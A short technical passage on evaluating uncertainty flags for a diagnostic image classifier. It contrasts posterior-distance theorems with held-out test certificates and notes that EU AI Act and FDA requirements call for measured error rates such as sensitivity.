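A theorem that compares two distributions over weights applies to every input, so its limit on the error in confidence holds even for a slide from an unfamiliar hospital. But it doesn't limit the number of unflagged misdiagnoses. A certificate computed from held-out slides does limit that number, though only for slides like those in the test set.

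A certificate works for any score, so it doesn't need a theorem about the posterior, and such a theorem can't replace a certificate when the inputs change. A diagnostic is most useful during development, when it can expose a wrong peak height, an untuned covariance or a software error before anyone pays for labelled cases.

Regulators mostly ask for test evidence. The European Union's AI Act calls for testing high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance, and for monitoring them after they reach the market. In its guidance on diagnostic tests, the US Food and Drug Administration asks for sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals. A flag's sensitivity is one minus its miss rate, so it can be estimated directly by counting misses on independent cases. A bound on the distance to a posterior could help explain how the flag works, but it would not supply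 the required error rates.
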